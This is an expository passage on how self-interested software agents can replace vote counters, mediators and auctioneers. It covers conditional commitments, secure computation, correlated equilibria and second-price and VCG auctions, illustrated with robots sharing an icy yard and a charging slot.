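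A virtual bargain can hardly be more binding than a real conversation, and real conversations sometimes change nothing. Gold and Colman recount an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about two hunters. Each gets 9 if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who chases a hare gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both chase hares. Whatever a hunter plans to do, he wants the other to hunt the stag, so he would promise to hunt it too even if he meant to chase a hare. The other hunter therefore learns nothing from his promise. AliceBot avoids this problem because it relies on BobBot's code rather than on promises from BobBot's negotiator.

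## A vote that each agent counts for itself

AliceBot and BobBot bargained as a pair, but larger groups often vote. If every agent can read all the ballots, each can count them and get the same total, so no official has to declare the result.

Suppose three delivery companies share a yard that ices over in winter. Each company's robot can contribute a sack of grit. A sack costs its owner 1 and is worth 1/2 to every company, including the owner. Grit on a shared yard is a *public good*, meaning it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed. Each company also has a base payoff of 1. The table shows what one company earns.

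| | Neither other robot contributes | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its robot contributes** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Its robot doesn't** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The robots vote on the proposal "all three contribute". Each company would earn 1.5 instead of 1, so all three robots vote yes, and each counts three votes to none. The proposal passes, but contributing still lowers a company's own payoff by 1/2 whatever the other two do, so none of the robots spreads any grit.

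### All three, or at least two

The robots need a rule that makes each contribution depend on the others, such as "if the vote passes, contribute only if all three will". Proof-based programs can follow this rule because of Löb's theorem, as on the snowy ramps, and simulation-based programs can follow it if they share a list of random numbers. If one company submits a robot that keeps its grit, the other two robots keep theirs, and that company earns 1 instead of 1.5, so compliance is an equilibrium.

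A more tolerant program is "contribute if at least two will", where each robot counts itself. If company C submits a robot that never contributes, A and B still meet the condition and contribute. C then earns 2, while A and B earn 1 each, the same as if the yard had stayed icy, so C gets the whole benefit. Three copies of this program are not an equilibrium, because any of the companies could gain 1/2 by submitting a robot that never contributes.

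Even the stricter program doesn't let a majority bind a minority. Suppose C uses only a corner of the yard, so each sack is worth 1/4 to it. If all three contributed, C would earn 0.75, which is less than 1. A and B can outvote C, but C does better by submitting a robot that never contributes, and A and B have nothing to gain from going ahead as a pair. A court could make C contribute its share. Without one, a proposal can take effect only if it leaves every company whose grit it needs at least as well off as before.

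### The price of unanimity

Suppose 20 robots share a bigger yard, with the same cost and benefit per sack. Batteries sometimes run flat, so each robot complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 comply is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. On the other days, no grit is spread, even if only one battery is flat.

A slightly lower threshold does much better. In the table, the robots can tell beforehand how many of the others will comply.

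| Contribute if | How often the yard gets gritted | A robot that complies when it can earns | A robot that never contributes earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 will | 36% | 4.40 | 1.00 |
| At least 18 will | 92% | 9.03 | 7.98 |
| At least 17 will | 98% | 9.43 | 9.50 |

The third column counts only the days on which the robot's own battery works. With a threshold of 18, the flat batteries discourage free riding. A robot that keeps its grit saves 1/2 if at least 18 of the other 19 comply, but if exactly 17 do, it stops the project and loses 8. With a threshold of 17, a single robot's contribution is decisive too rarely, so a robot does better by free riding. The threshold of 18 would no longer discourage free riding if the batteries became perfectly reliable, because then no single robot's contribution would be decisive.

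People accept unanimity rules readily in small groups. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, put 96 students into groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 points per round, and each point contributed paid everyone in the group 0.4. The students could consent to an agreement to contribute all their points, which took effect only if all four consented. About 80% consented at the start, and 10 of the 12 groups reached agreement in more than half of the rounds. From the third round on, students contributed at least 75% of their points on average.

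When the agreement covered only half of the points, 5 of 12 groups agreed that often. Some students refused it but offered more than half, apparently to show the others that they could all do better. In both versions a computer carried out the agreement, so nobody could consent and then keep the points. The results are therefore evidence that people will agree to a unanimity rule, but they don't show that people would obey one without an operator.

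*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) found that institutions almost never formed once groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. Part of the reason may be that larger groups are less likely to agree unanimously. If everyone has to consent and each person does so 80% of the time, a group of four agrees 41% of the time and a group of twelve only 7%.

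### Contributors and outsiders

A smaller group can cooperate without the others. Suppose five robots share the yard, and A, B and C each run the rule "contribute only if all three of us will". Each of the three earns 1.5. If one of them stopped contributing, the other two would stop as well, and all three would earn 1. D and E contribute nothing and earn 2.5 each. If either of them contributed too, it would earn only 2. No company gains by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium. Gürdal and colleagues describe the same split in a five-player game with a return of 0.4.

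There are ten ways to choose the three contributors, and every company would rather be an outsider. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* explains that if an institution governs only its members, players can free ride on those who form it, so the same dilemma arises over whether to join. A company might stay outside by being the first to publish a robot that never contributes. The others could still grit the yard without it, and three of them would rather earn 1.5 than 1.

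The robots can also have different conditions. In a mechanism that Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, tested in the laboratory, each player names the smallest total number of contributors at which it is willing to contribute. Suppose that A names two, B and C name three, D names five, and E refuses to contribute at all. Each robot can work out the result for itself:

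1. Start with all five robots on the list.
2. Cross off E, which leaves four.
3. Cross off D, because four is fewer than five.
4. A, B and C remain, and three contributors are enough for all of them.

This requires no proofs or simulations, because the conditions refer to the number of contributors, not to anyone's code. Each robot still has to know that the published conditions control the other robots. The robots also have to agree to look for the largest list of contributors consistent with every condition, because an empty list is consistent too, since nobody has promised to contribute alone. In Reischmann and Oechssler's experiment, people contributed significantly more under this mechanism than when they simply chose their contributions.

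### Offers that fit together

Heitzig designed a more general version. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) applies it to emissions. Each country passes a law stating how much it will cut, depending on how much the others cut. A country can offer any schedule as long as it never offers less when others do more. The laws then bind the countries to the largest combination of cuts that satisfies every law.

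In one example, country A passes a law offering to cut 1 gigatonne of emissions for every 2 that the world cuts, up to 10 a year. B, C and D each pass a law offering to cut 8 if the world cuts at least 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34 and meet all four conditions, so they become binding without a treaty. If D repealed its law, the total would fall to 26, B and C would no longer have to cut, and A would have no cuts to match.

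Heitzig and colleagues note that the equilibria of this mechanism can be read as program equilibria in which the laws are the programs. They assumed full compliance in their simulations. In reality, each country would need its own courts to hold it to its law, so the scheme relies on many national governments instead of one world government. In a simple game, neural networks that had to learn which offers to make did significantly better with the mechanism than without it, but they didn't reach the equilibria that the theory predicts. Results in a larger climate model were mixed.

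*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) proves that any outcome that leaves no player worse off than no cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of the mechanism, including no cooperation itself. In a *strong equilibrium*, which is a stricter standard, no group of players can change their commitments together so that every member gains. The paper also proves that the strong equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in the *core*, meaning that no group could make all its members better off if everyone outside the group gave nothing.

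An icy yard with three robots fails this test, because all three companies gain by switching together to "contribute only if all three will". The split with three contributors and two outsiders passes. The outsiders already earn 2.5, which is what they would earn if all five contributed, so the contributors can't offer them any gain from joining.

Conditional offers can also link very different actions. The paper reconstructs the deal that seven countries struck at the 1978 Bonn summit after long preparation. The United States would act on oil if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth, Germany would raise its growth if Britain cut tariffs, and so on through Japan and Canada back to the United States. Eight statements, two of them unconditional, produce the whole package. If any country withdrew its conditional promise, only the two unconditional concessions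 would remain.

Agents that don't know each other's preferences need a way to find a good combination of actions. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) has them play repeatedly and make two offers per round. A company might offer half a sack if the others give one sack in total, and a full sack if they give two. The first offer protects the current arrangement and the second proposes a better one. The mechanism picks a combination that satisfies at least one offer from every player, then rewrites everyone's offers to match it. Oechssler proves that players eventually reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, provided they only make offers that they expect to leave them no worse off and that can't hurt them whatever the others offer.

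Two parts of this mechanism are hard to do without an operator. It picks at random among the combinations that work, so agents that ran it separately would need the same random numbers. When each contribution is a single number, agents can avoid this problem by taking the largest total, as Oechssler suggests. Players also see only the rewritten offers, which is one of Oechssler's reasons for assuming that they treat those offers as a forecast of the next round. That reason doesn't apply to agents that do the rewriting themselves, because they have seen the original offers.

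There is some evidence that conditional offers work in larger groups. Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment by Casari and colleagues in which the mechanism succeeded with as many as 15 people. He also helped organise a fundraiser for Ukraine in which each donor promised to give X euros, a number of their choosing, if at least X people promised at least that much. It raised more than €60,000.

### An election that each state adds up

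The closest thing to a self-counted vote among governments is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Electors from each state choose the US president, and a candidate needs a majority, 270 electoral votes, to win. Member states promise to give all their electors to the winner of the nationwide popular vote, but only once the members together have at least 270, so no state has to act alone.

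Under the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative to the Agreement Among the States*, the chief election official of each member state adds up the votes from all the states, and no central body announces the national result. So that they all add up the same numbers, each official must accept another state's official count as conclusive if that state completed it by the federal deadline. The compact governs an election only if its members hold a majority of the electoral votes on 20 July of that year. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a presidential term stays bound until the next president or vice president has qualified. If the national vote is tied, each state's electors go to the candidate with the most votes in that state.

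Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). The compact now has 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 electoral votes. After the November midterms, Greene (2026) wrote in *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here's How* that the threshold was within reach if Democrats chose to pursue it. According to National Popular Vote (2026), which campaigns for the compact, Democrats won full control of five more states, which have 61 electoral votes between them. If all five joined, the total would be 283.

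A state's reasons to deviate would be almost the reverse of a company's in the yard, where a company gains by keeping the grit if the others carry on regardless. With 283 votes in the compact, a state with 13 or fewer votes could break its promise without changing the winner, so it would gain little. A larger state might be able to change the winner, and would be tempted to if its own voters had backed the loser. The count has no central operator, but the compact still relies on state laws, officials and courts to hold states to their promises, and no election has yet tested it.

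### Votes that go round in a circle

Three voters always produce a clear majority on a yes-or-no question, but they may not when choosing among three options. Suppose the robots have enough grit for only one place, and their rankings are as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | bridge | ramp | yard |
| **B** | ramp | yard | bridge |
| **C** | yard | bridge | ramp |

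A and C prefer the bridge to the ramp, A and B prefer the ramp to the yard, and B and C prefer the yard to the bridge. Whichever place the robots choose, a majority prefers another. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, such a *majority cycle* occurs one time in 18.

The robots could vote on two places first and then put the winner against the third, but the order decides the result:

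- **Bridge against ramp first:** the bridge wins, then loses to the yard.
- **Ramp against yard first:** the ramp wins, then loses to the bridge.
- **Yard against bridge first:** the yard wins, then loses to the ramp.

If three robots read the same ballots and count them correctly, but each in a different order, they would set off for three different places. The rule they share must therefore fix the order of the votes or break the cycle some other way. Letting the lowest serial number decide is easy to compute but always favours the same company. A joint coin toss, like the one Kalai and colleagues built into commitment devices, would treat the companies equally.

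### Preferences that designers choose

Suppose the robots agree to vote between the bridge and the ramp first. With the rankings in the table, the yard wins, which is A's last choice. But if A's robot falsely ranks the ramp above the bridge, A's first choice, the ramp beats the bridge and then the yard, and A gets its second choice.

A better voting rule can't remove this problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, applies to every rule that picks one winner without using chance, if at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any way. Under any such rule, either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking, or the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets its favourite of the options that can win.

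Readable code doesn't prevent strategic voting, because a company can misstate its preferences when it designs its robot. B's robot can read A's program, find the ranking "ramp, bridge, yard", and prove that A's robot votes according to this ranking and will obey the result. A's robot isn't lying, since its designers gave it that ranking, but the company's own ranking appears nowhere in the code. The designers are in effect casting a ballot when they choose which preferences the robot displays, so the theorem applies to them instead. A company could also give its robot a low value for grit, so that the others expect it to stay out and go ahead without it.

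Counting the votes separately can even make manipulation easier, because the robots have to read each other's ballots to count them, so the ballots can't be secret. A company that submits its program last can calculate exactly which ranking serves it best. If all the companies have to submit at the same time, each can only guess which ranking that is.

The theorem doesn't cover every vote. With only two options, nobody gains by misreporting under majority rule, so the original vote on gritting the yard is safe from it. Some questions also limit the rankings voters can plausibly have. Suppose the companies vote on a starting time, and each prefers times closer to its own favourite. If the favourites are five, six and eight o'clock and the rule picks the middle one, they start at six. The company that prefers eight can't make the start later by asking for nine, and asking for a time before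 six would only make it earlier. For questions like where to spread the grit, the robots could draw one ballot at random and go to its first choice. No company then gains by misreporting, but the robots need a shared random number, and they may end up at a place the other two companies both ranked last.

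## A mediator replaced by messages between the players

Robots that count their own votes have to see every ballot. A trusted official could instead collect the ballots in sealed envelopes and announce only the winner. Such an official is a *mediator*, a trusted party that receives private inputs and either recommends an action to each player or acts for the players. Agents can easily simulate a mediator's calculations, but an agent that runs all the calculations itself also learns what the mediator would have told everyone else.

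### Why the secret matters

Suppose two robots arrive at a loading bay, and each can rush in or hold back. If both hold back, they share the bay and earn 6 each. If only one rushes, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both rush, they crash and earn nothing. This is the game of Chicken, which the mathematician Robert Aumann used in the 1970s to show how a mediator can help the players.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
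|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one robot rushes and the other holds back. In the third, each robot holds back with probability 2/3, and both average 4⅔.

A public signal, such as a coin toss that both robots can see, lets them choose among these equilibria but adds no new ones. Both robots know the same things after seeing the signal, so what they do next must be an equilibrium of the game itself. Tossing a coin to decide who rushes gives each robot 4.5 on average. If the robots are treated equally, a public signal can therefore give each of them at most 4⅔ on average, the payoff in the third equilibrium.

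A mediator can do better by picking one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and telling each robot only its own action.

- **If A hears "rush"**, it knows that B is holding back. Obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6.
- **If A hears "hold back"**, B is equally likely to hold back or rush. Obeying earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

The same holds for B, so neither robot gains by disobeying, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Economists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. If the mediator instead picks "both hold back" half the time and each of the other two cells a quarter of the time, each robot's average rises to 5.25. No correlated equilibrium of this game gives the two robots a higher total.

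This works only if neither robot sees the whole draw. If A knew that the mediator had picked "both hold back", A would rush and earn 7 instead of 6. Two robots that simulate the mediator with a shared random number both see the whole draw, so they can't get more than 4⅔ each this way.

Robots that can commit to readable programs don't need the secret here. Each can commit to holding back if it can prove that the other will hold back, and to rushing otherwise. They then earn 6 each. The mediator helps robots that remain free to choose at the last moment.

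### Two robots and an encrypted list

Two robots with unlimited computing power can't replace this mediator just by talking. Both of them see every message, so a conversation works like a public signal. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, got around this limit by assuming that neither robot has enough computing power to break the other's encryption, so a robot can hold a message it can't read.

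In their protocol, the robots start from a public list of the three pairs of actions that the mediator could pick.

1. A shuffles the list, encrypts the two halves of each pair separately and sends the result to B.
2. B picks a pair at random without being able to read it. B re-encrypts A's half, so that A can't recognise which pair it came from, and sends it back.
3. A decrypts its half and learns its own action.
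4. A reveals all of B's halves in their shuffled order. B looks up the one it picked and learns its own action.

If B's action is "hold back", two of the three pairs fit, and B can't tell which one it picked. A is equally uncertain when its own action is "hold back". Listing "both hold back" twice produces the better version, with an average of 5.25. A finite list can only produce probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, but *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) describes a protocol for five or more players that also handles probabilities such as √2/2.

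To discourage cheating, each robot attaches a *zero-knowledge proof* to its main steps. The proof shows that the robot followed the protocol and reveals nothing else. The exchange takes five messages. If one robot cheats or stops early, the other rushes, which limits the first robot's payoff to its threat point of 2. Even a robot that has just read "hold back" expects a payoff of 4, so it has no reason to quit.

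That threat is believable at the loading bay, because a robot that expects the other to rush does best by holding back. In other games, punishing also hurts the punisher, who may then choose not to do it. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen) shows that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without such empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* describes a variant of the protocol that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria.

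The robots can let each other read the code of this protocol, as long as they draw their keys and other random numbers afterwards and keep them private. The protocol can't work without private random numbers, whereas Cooper and colleagues' simulation-based programs had to punish anyone who used them.

### Splitting a secret

Larger groups can keep secrets without encrypting the data itself, provided each pair can exchange messages that nobody else can read. The basic tool is *secret sharing*, which splits a number into pieces that are useless on their own. The simplest version of a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 hides the number as the starting height of a straight line with a random slope. Each robot receives one point on the line. Any two points are enough to work out the line and the number, but a single point fits every possible number equally well.

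Three robots can use this to hold a secret vote. A and B vote yes (1), and C votes no (0). The robots do their arithmetic on a clock with the numbers 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1. A picks a slope of 3 for its line, B picks 5 and C picks 2. Each robot keeps its own point on its line and sends the other two robots theirs.

| | A's point | B's point | C's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's ballot (1)** | 4 | 7 | 10 |
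| **B's ballot (1)** | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| **C's ballot (0)** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Sum** | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Each robot adds up its own column and announces only the sum. The three sums lie on a line that starts at 2, so there were two yes votes. No robot has seen another's ballot, although C can work out from the total that both others voted yes.

Multiplying shared numbers takes extra messages. With addition and multiplication, the robots can calculate any function of a finite set of inputs. In this method, called *secure computation*, everyone learns the result, but nobody learns more about the others' inputs than they can work out from the result and their own input.

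The vote goes wrong if C announces a false sum. The three points then no longer lie on one line, so A knows that B or C is lying but not which. With four robots and one liar, the three honest points lie on a line, and no other line passes through three of the four, so the honest robots can ignore the false point. More generally, $n$ players can compute any such function securely if fewer than a third of them are malicious, a classic result from 1988 that *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) restates.

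### How many players it takes

A mediator's replacement has to withstand both selfish and malicious players. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates the difference with people at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who stay then get 0. No group gains by leaving, so the arrangement withstands selfish players. But if a single player leaves for some unexpected reason, everyone else's payoff drops from 2 to 0.

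An equilibrium is *(k, t)-robust* if up to $t$ players with unknown goals can't make the others worse off, and no group of up to $k$ selfish players can all gain by deviating, even with help from those $t$. A Nash equilibrium is the case $k = 1$, $t = 0$.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proved in 2006 that enough players can replace a mediator by exchanging messages and keep an equilibrium (k, t)-robust. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) extended these results and determined their limits. The number of players required depends on the available tools. The last two columns of the table give the smallest group that can tolerate one selfish player, and one selfish and one malicious player.

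| Available tools | Condition | One selfish | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | $n > 3k + 3t$ | 4 | 7 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment | $n > 2k + 3t$ | 3 | 6 |
| Private messages and public broadcasts* | $n > 2k + 2t$ | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography* | $n > k + 3t$ | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys* | $n > k + t$ | 2 | 3 |

*\*A player may still gain a small amount by deviating, but the designers can make it as small as they like.*

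Below each of the first four thresholds, there are games in which those tools can't replace the mediator. Other games may need fewer players.

The proofs for the first threshold draw on an old problem in computer science, *Byzantine agreement*, in which a general's soldiers must all make the same decision even though some of the army may be traitors. If the general tells one soldier to attack, and a second soldier reports that the general told him to retreat, the first soldier can't tell which of them is lying. All the messages arrive, unlike those in the coordinated attack problem, but their senders may lie.

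Digital signatures help because the second soldier can show the general's signed order. To check a signature, the soldiers need a trusted directory that matches each key to its owner. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the trust from the mediator to the directory. They argue that groups that form at short notice on the internet may find a directory easier to trust than an intermediary.

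A *punishment* in the table is a set of actions that leaves every player worse off than in the original equilibrium, even if up to $k + t$ players refuse to take part. It deters cheating, but only if nobody knows when the conversation will end. Abraham and colleagues prove this with a game in which three players hold pieces of a secret number, 0 or 1, and each must announce the number. All three earn 1 if they all get it right. Otherwise, a player who gets it wrong loses 3, and a player who gets it right earns 2.

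If the exchange has a fixed maximum length, some round must be the last in which anyone learns the number. In that round, a player can send false information, learn the number from the others and sometimes keep one of them from learning it. By then it's too late for the threat of punishment to deter the player. An earlier protocol by Ben-Porath had a fixed length, so it can't work in general.

The remedy is to make the end unpredictable, as the ε-grounded program does for simulations. Suppose each round reveals the secret with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise reveals a blank. Suppose also that the players all announce 0 if they detect a false piece. A player who cheats in a real round earns 1.5 on average, because the others are still right if the number is 0. A player who cheats in a blank round has learned nothing and earns at most −0.5 on average. An honest player earns 1, so no player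 gains by cheating if $\alpha$ is at most three quarters.

### When messages arrive late

The table assumes everyone's messages arrive on schedule. If a message can take arbitrarily long, a robot can't tell whether another robot is slow or has stopped taking part. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) proved that more than $4k + 4t$ players are enough in this case, and Geffner and Halpern showed that no smaller number is enough in general. A group with one selfish player now needs five members instead of four, and a group with one of each kind needs nine instead of seven. If the players accept a small probability of error, the requirement returns to $n > 3k + 3t$.

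Delays also affect whose inputs count. Because up to $t$ players may never reply, the others must be able to finish without them. In a vote among nine robots that must tolerate two malicious ones, the tally might leave out the votes of two honest robots whose messages were slow.

If messages can be delayed without limit, the conversation may also never finish. Abraham and colleagues let each player leave a "will", an instruction to be carried out if the player waits forever. If the wills contain a punishment, nobody gains by stalling, and slightly smaller groups are enough to replace the mediator. For robots, something outside the conversation would have to carry out the will, such as a timer that triggers it at a deadline.

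### What a replacement has to preserve

Cryptographers judge these protocols by whether a malicious participant can distort the result or learn something it shouldn't, while economists judge them by whether following the protocol is an equilibrium. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Halpern and Pass proved that the two standards are essentially equivalent if the protocol has to work in every game.

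They call a protocol a *universal implementation* of a mediator if, in every game where giving the mediator honest inputs and following its advice is an equilibrium, running the protocol with the same inputs is also an equilibrium. This includes games in which computation lowers a player's payoff.

This test implicitly requires privacy. If the protocol leaked A's input to B, then in some game B could use that information to hurt A. A would be willing to talk to the mediator in that game but not to run the protocol, so the protocol would fail the test.

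The cryptographic half of the theorem is a variant of secure computation. It requires that whatever a cheating player can do by attacking the protocol, it could also have done with the mediator, using about the same amount of computation each time. Without the requirement of matching computation, an attack might save the player so much computing time that cheating became worthwhile.

In some games, players would use the mediator but not the protocol if running the protocol lowered their payoffs more than asking the mediator did. Halpern and Pass therefore limit the theorem to cases where both lower payoffs by the same amount. This holds if small amounts of computation don't lower payoffs, or if the mediator charges a fee equal to the loss from running the protocol.

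The theorem means that assuming selfish rather than malicious players doesn't make it any easier to design a protocol that has to work in every game. But a designer who knows that the players are afraid of being caught, or don't mind revealing part of their inputs, may be able to use a much simpler protocol.

### Mediators that act for the players

A mediator that only makes recommendations can't get the snowy ramps swept, because a robot earns 1 more by leaving the snow unswept, whatever the mediator recommends. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied a more powerful mediator, which asks players for the right to act on their behalf. Players can decline and act for themselves.

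On the ramps, such a mediator could announce: "If both robots delegate to me, both will sweep. If only one does, it will leave the snow." If both delegate, each earns 2. A robot that declines earns at most 1, because the mediator then leaves its ramp unswept, so delegating is an equilibrium. The two robots also can't both gain by deviating together, since no outcome gives both more than 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz call an arrangement a *strong mediated equilibrium* if no group of players can all gain by deviating together.

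*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, reports that mediators of this kind can achieve better results for the group than Nash or correlated equilibria, though not as good as those a central authority could achieve. The results also depend on the information a mediator has. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared route-choosing mediators that had different information, and found a natural class of them that makes fair and efficient outcomes stable even when groups of users deviate together.

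Exchanging messages can't replace the mediator on the ramps, because that mediator keeps no secrets. Even if two robots ran a flawless secure computation that output "both sweep", each would still leave the snow. They need a way to commit to sweeping, which DupocBot provides by sweeping only if it can prove that the other robot will. Private messages can replace a mediator that recommends actions, and readable programs can replace one that acts, but the two substitutes aren't interchangeable.

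### What can't be simulated

Each agent can work out for itself the rule, the list of possible outcomes and everything that follows from public data, but private information has to come from the agent that has it. For example, B may know every line of A's code without knowing how urgent today's parcel is.

Agents also have to communicate if they want their actions to be linked in a way that neither can fully see. Without messages, each robot at the loading bay has only public information and its own random numbers, which are independent of the other robot's. A and B can each run a perfect copy of the mediator, but both robots see the whole draw if the copies use public random numbers, and the two draws don't match if they use private ones.

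Part of the exchange can be public. Lehrer (1996) proved that a simple machine can produce any correlated equilibrium with fractional probabilities if its inputs are private, even when its outputs are public. If the inputs are also public, players may reveal less. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) finds that public announcements can convey information only under stricter conditions than a mediator needs.

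Secure computation can keep inputs secret, as it did for Danish farmers' bids in a real auction, but it doesn't stop participants from entering false ones. If a robot would gain by falsely telling a mediator that its parcel is urgent, it would gain just as much by entering the same lie into the protocol.

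## An auction without an auctioneer

Some auction rules give bidders no reason to bid falsely. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a fourth company owns a charging point and sells the eight o'clock slot to one of three robots. The slot is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If they all bid their true values, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3, and the other two gain nothing.

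A robot's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, because the price comes from someone else's bid. The table shows what B gains from three possible bids, depending on what its strongest rival bids.

| B bids | Strongest rival bids 5 | Strongest rival bids 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0 | 0 |
| **7 (its true value)** | 2 | 0 |
| **11** | 2 | -3 |

B can miss a slot it would have bought for 5 if it bids 4, or pay more than the slot is worth to it if it bids 11. Bidding its true value is never worse than any other bid, so B doesn't have to guess what the others will do. If winners paid their own bids, A would want to bid just over 7 and would have to guess that amount.

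### What an auctioneer can lie about

A dishonest auctioneer could tell A that the second-highest bid was 9.90. A couldn't detect the lie, because a rival could plausibly have bid that much. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls an auction *credible* if the auctioneer can't gain by cheating in ways that always leave each bidder with an innocent explanation. It quotes an auctioneer in Connecticut who charged a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

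In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. They prove that an auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue and charges only the winner cannot at once be credible, take a single round and make truthful bidding the best choice whatever the others do. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid and knows what it was, but bidders then have a reason to bid less than their true value. An ascending auction keeps bidding truthful but takes many rounds. It is credible because an auctioneer who invents bids to push up the price risks driving out the last real bidder. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible if only the seller knows her own costs.

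As Akbarpour and Li note, the problem disappears if the bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same time. Each robot then sees the bids of 10, 7 and 4 and calculates the price itself, so nobody can misquote one robot's bid to another. The owner could still secretly enter a robot of its own and have it bid 9, making A pay 2 more. Recounting the bids wouldn't reveal this, because the owner's robot would have actually made that bid.

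An honest auctioneer also collects the bids, computes the result, and makes the winner pay and the losers give way. Without an auctioneer, someone still has to do this work.

### Collecting the bids

The robots have to bid without seeing each other's bids. Otherwise, the owner's secret robot could wait for A's bid of 10 and then bid 9.90. *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) mentions the standard remedy, a *commitment scheme*. Each robot first publishes its bid in a scrambled form that nobody else can read and that the robot can't change later. Once all the scrambled bids are in, the robots reveal their actual bids.

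Someone could still cheat by refusing to reveal a bid. Suppose the owner enters four secret robots with bids of 6, 8, 9 and 11. After A reveals its 10, the owner reveals only the 9. The rule must therefore penalize unrevealed bids, for example through the loss of a deposit.

### Computing the result

With three bids for one slot, every robot can do the whole calculation, and a robot that gets the price wrong misleads only itself. The calculation is harder if the owner sells 20 slots at once and some robots want particular combinations, because there are about 3.5 billion ways to divide the slots among three robots. The robots may want to share the work, but then each has to rely on its rivals' calculations.

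Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, looked for ways to make those calculations trustworthy. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to many items. Facebook used one to sell advertisements, as Varian and Harris reported in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014). Each bidder pays for the value that the others lose because it takes part. If $V_{-i}$ is the highest total value the others could get without bidder $i$, and $v_j(k^*)$ is what bidder $j$ gets from the chosen allocation $k^*$, bidder $i$ pays

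$$p_i = V_{-i} - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(k^*).$$

With a single slot, B and C could get 7 without A and get nothing when A wins, so A pays 7.

Under this rule, A wants the group to find the best allocation, but it also wants $V_{-A}$ to look small. If A calculated $V_{-A}$ alone, it could report that the slot was worthless to B and C, and pay nothing.

Dropping $V_{-i}$ from the formula would remove the temptation, because each bidder would then *receive* the value that the others get. All the bidders would want the best allocation and have no reason to miscalculate. But B and C would each receive 10 and A would pay nothing, so the owner would pay out 20 to give the slot away.

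Parkes and Shneidman suggest three methods that take less work. One is to keep each bidder from calculating its own price. B and C work out $V_{-A}$, A and C work out $V_{-B}$, and so on. A can still get B's price wrong, but it gains nothing by doing so.

Another method gives each piece of the calculation to two bidders. If their answers differ, a central computer repeats the calculation and punishes whoever was wrong. It shouldn't punish both without checking, because one bidder could then threaten to disagree unless the other supported a false answer.

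In the last method, bidders answer questions only about their own preferences. In an ascending auction, for example, each robot says whether it would still buy at 5, then at 6, and so on. Its answers must be consistent, so a robot that drops out at 6 can't come back at 8. Answering falsely therefore only amounts to pretending to have a different value, which the price rule already makes unprofitable.

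Parkes and Shneidman call these implementations *faithful* because no bidder gains by departing from its algorithm as long as the others follow theirs, even if it knows the others' values. Faithfulness doesn't rule out a deal between two bidders, such as B understating $V_{-A}$ in return for a share of what A saves. The result assumes that bidders do as asked when they have nothing to gain either way. If computation takes even a little effort, A has a reason to skip calculating B's price.

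All three methods still use a centre that receives the bids over a secure channel and enforces the outcome. The bidders do much of the centre's computation, but Parkes and Shneidman leave open how to enforce the outcome without it.

### The Danish sugar beet auction

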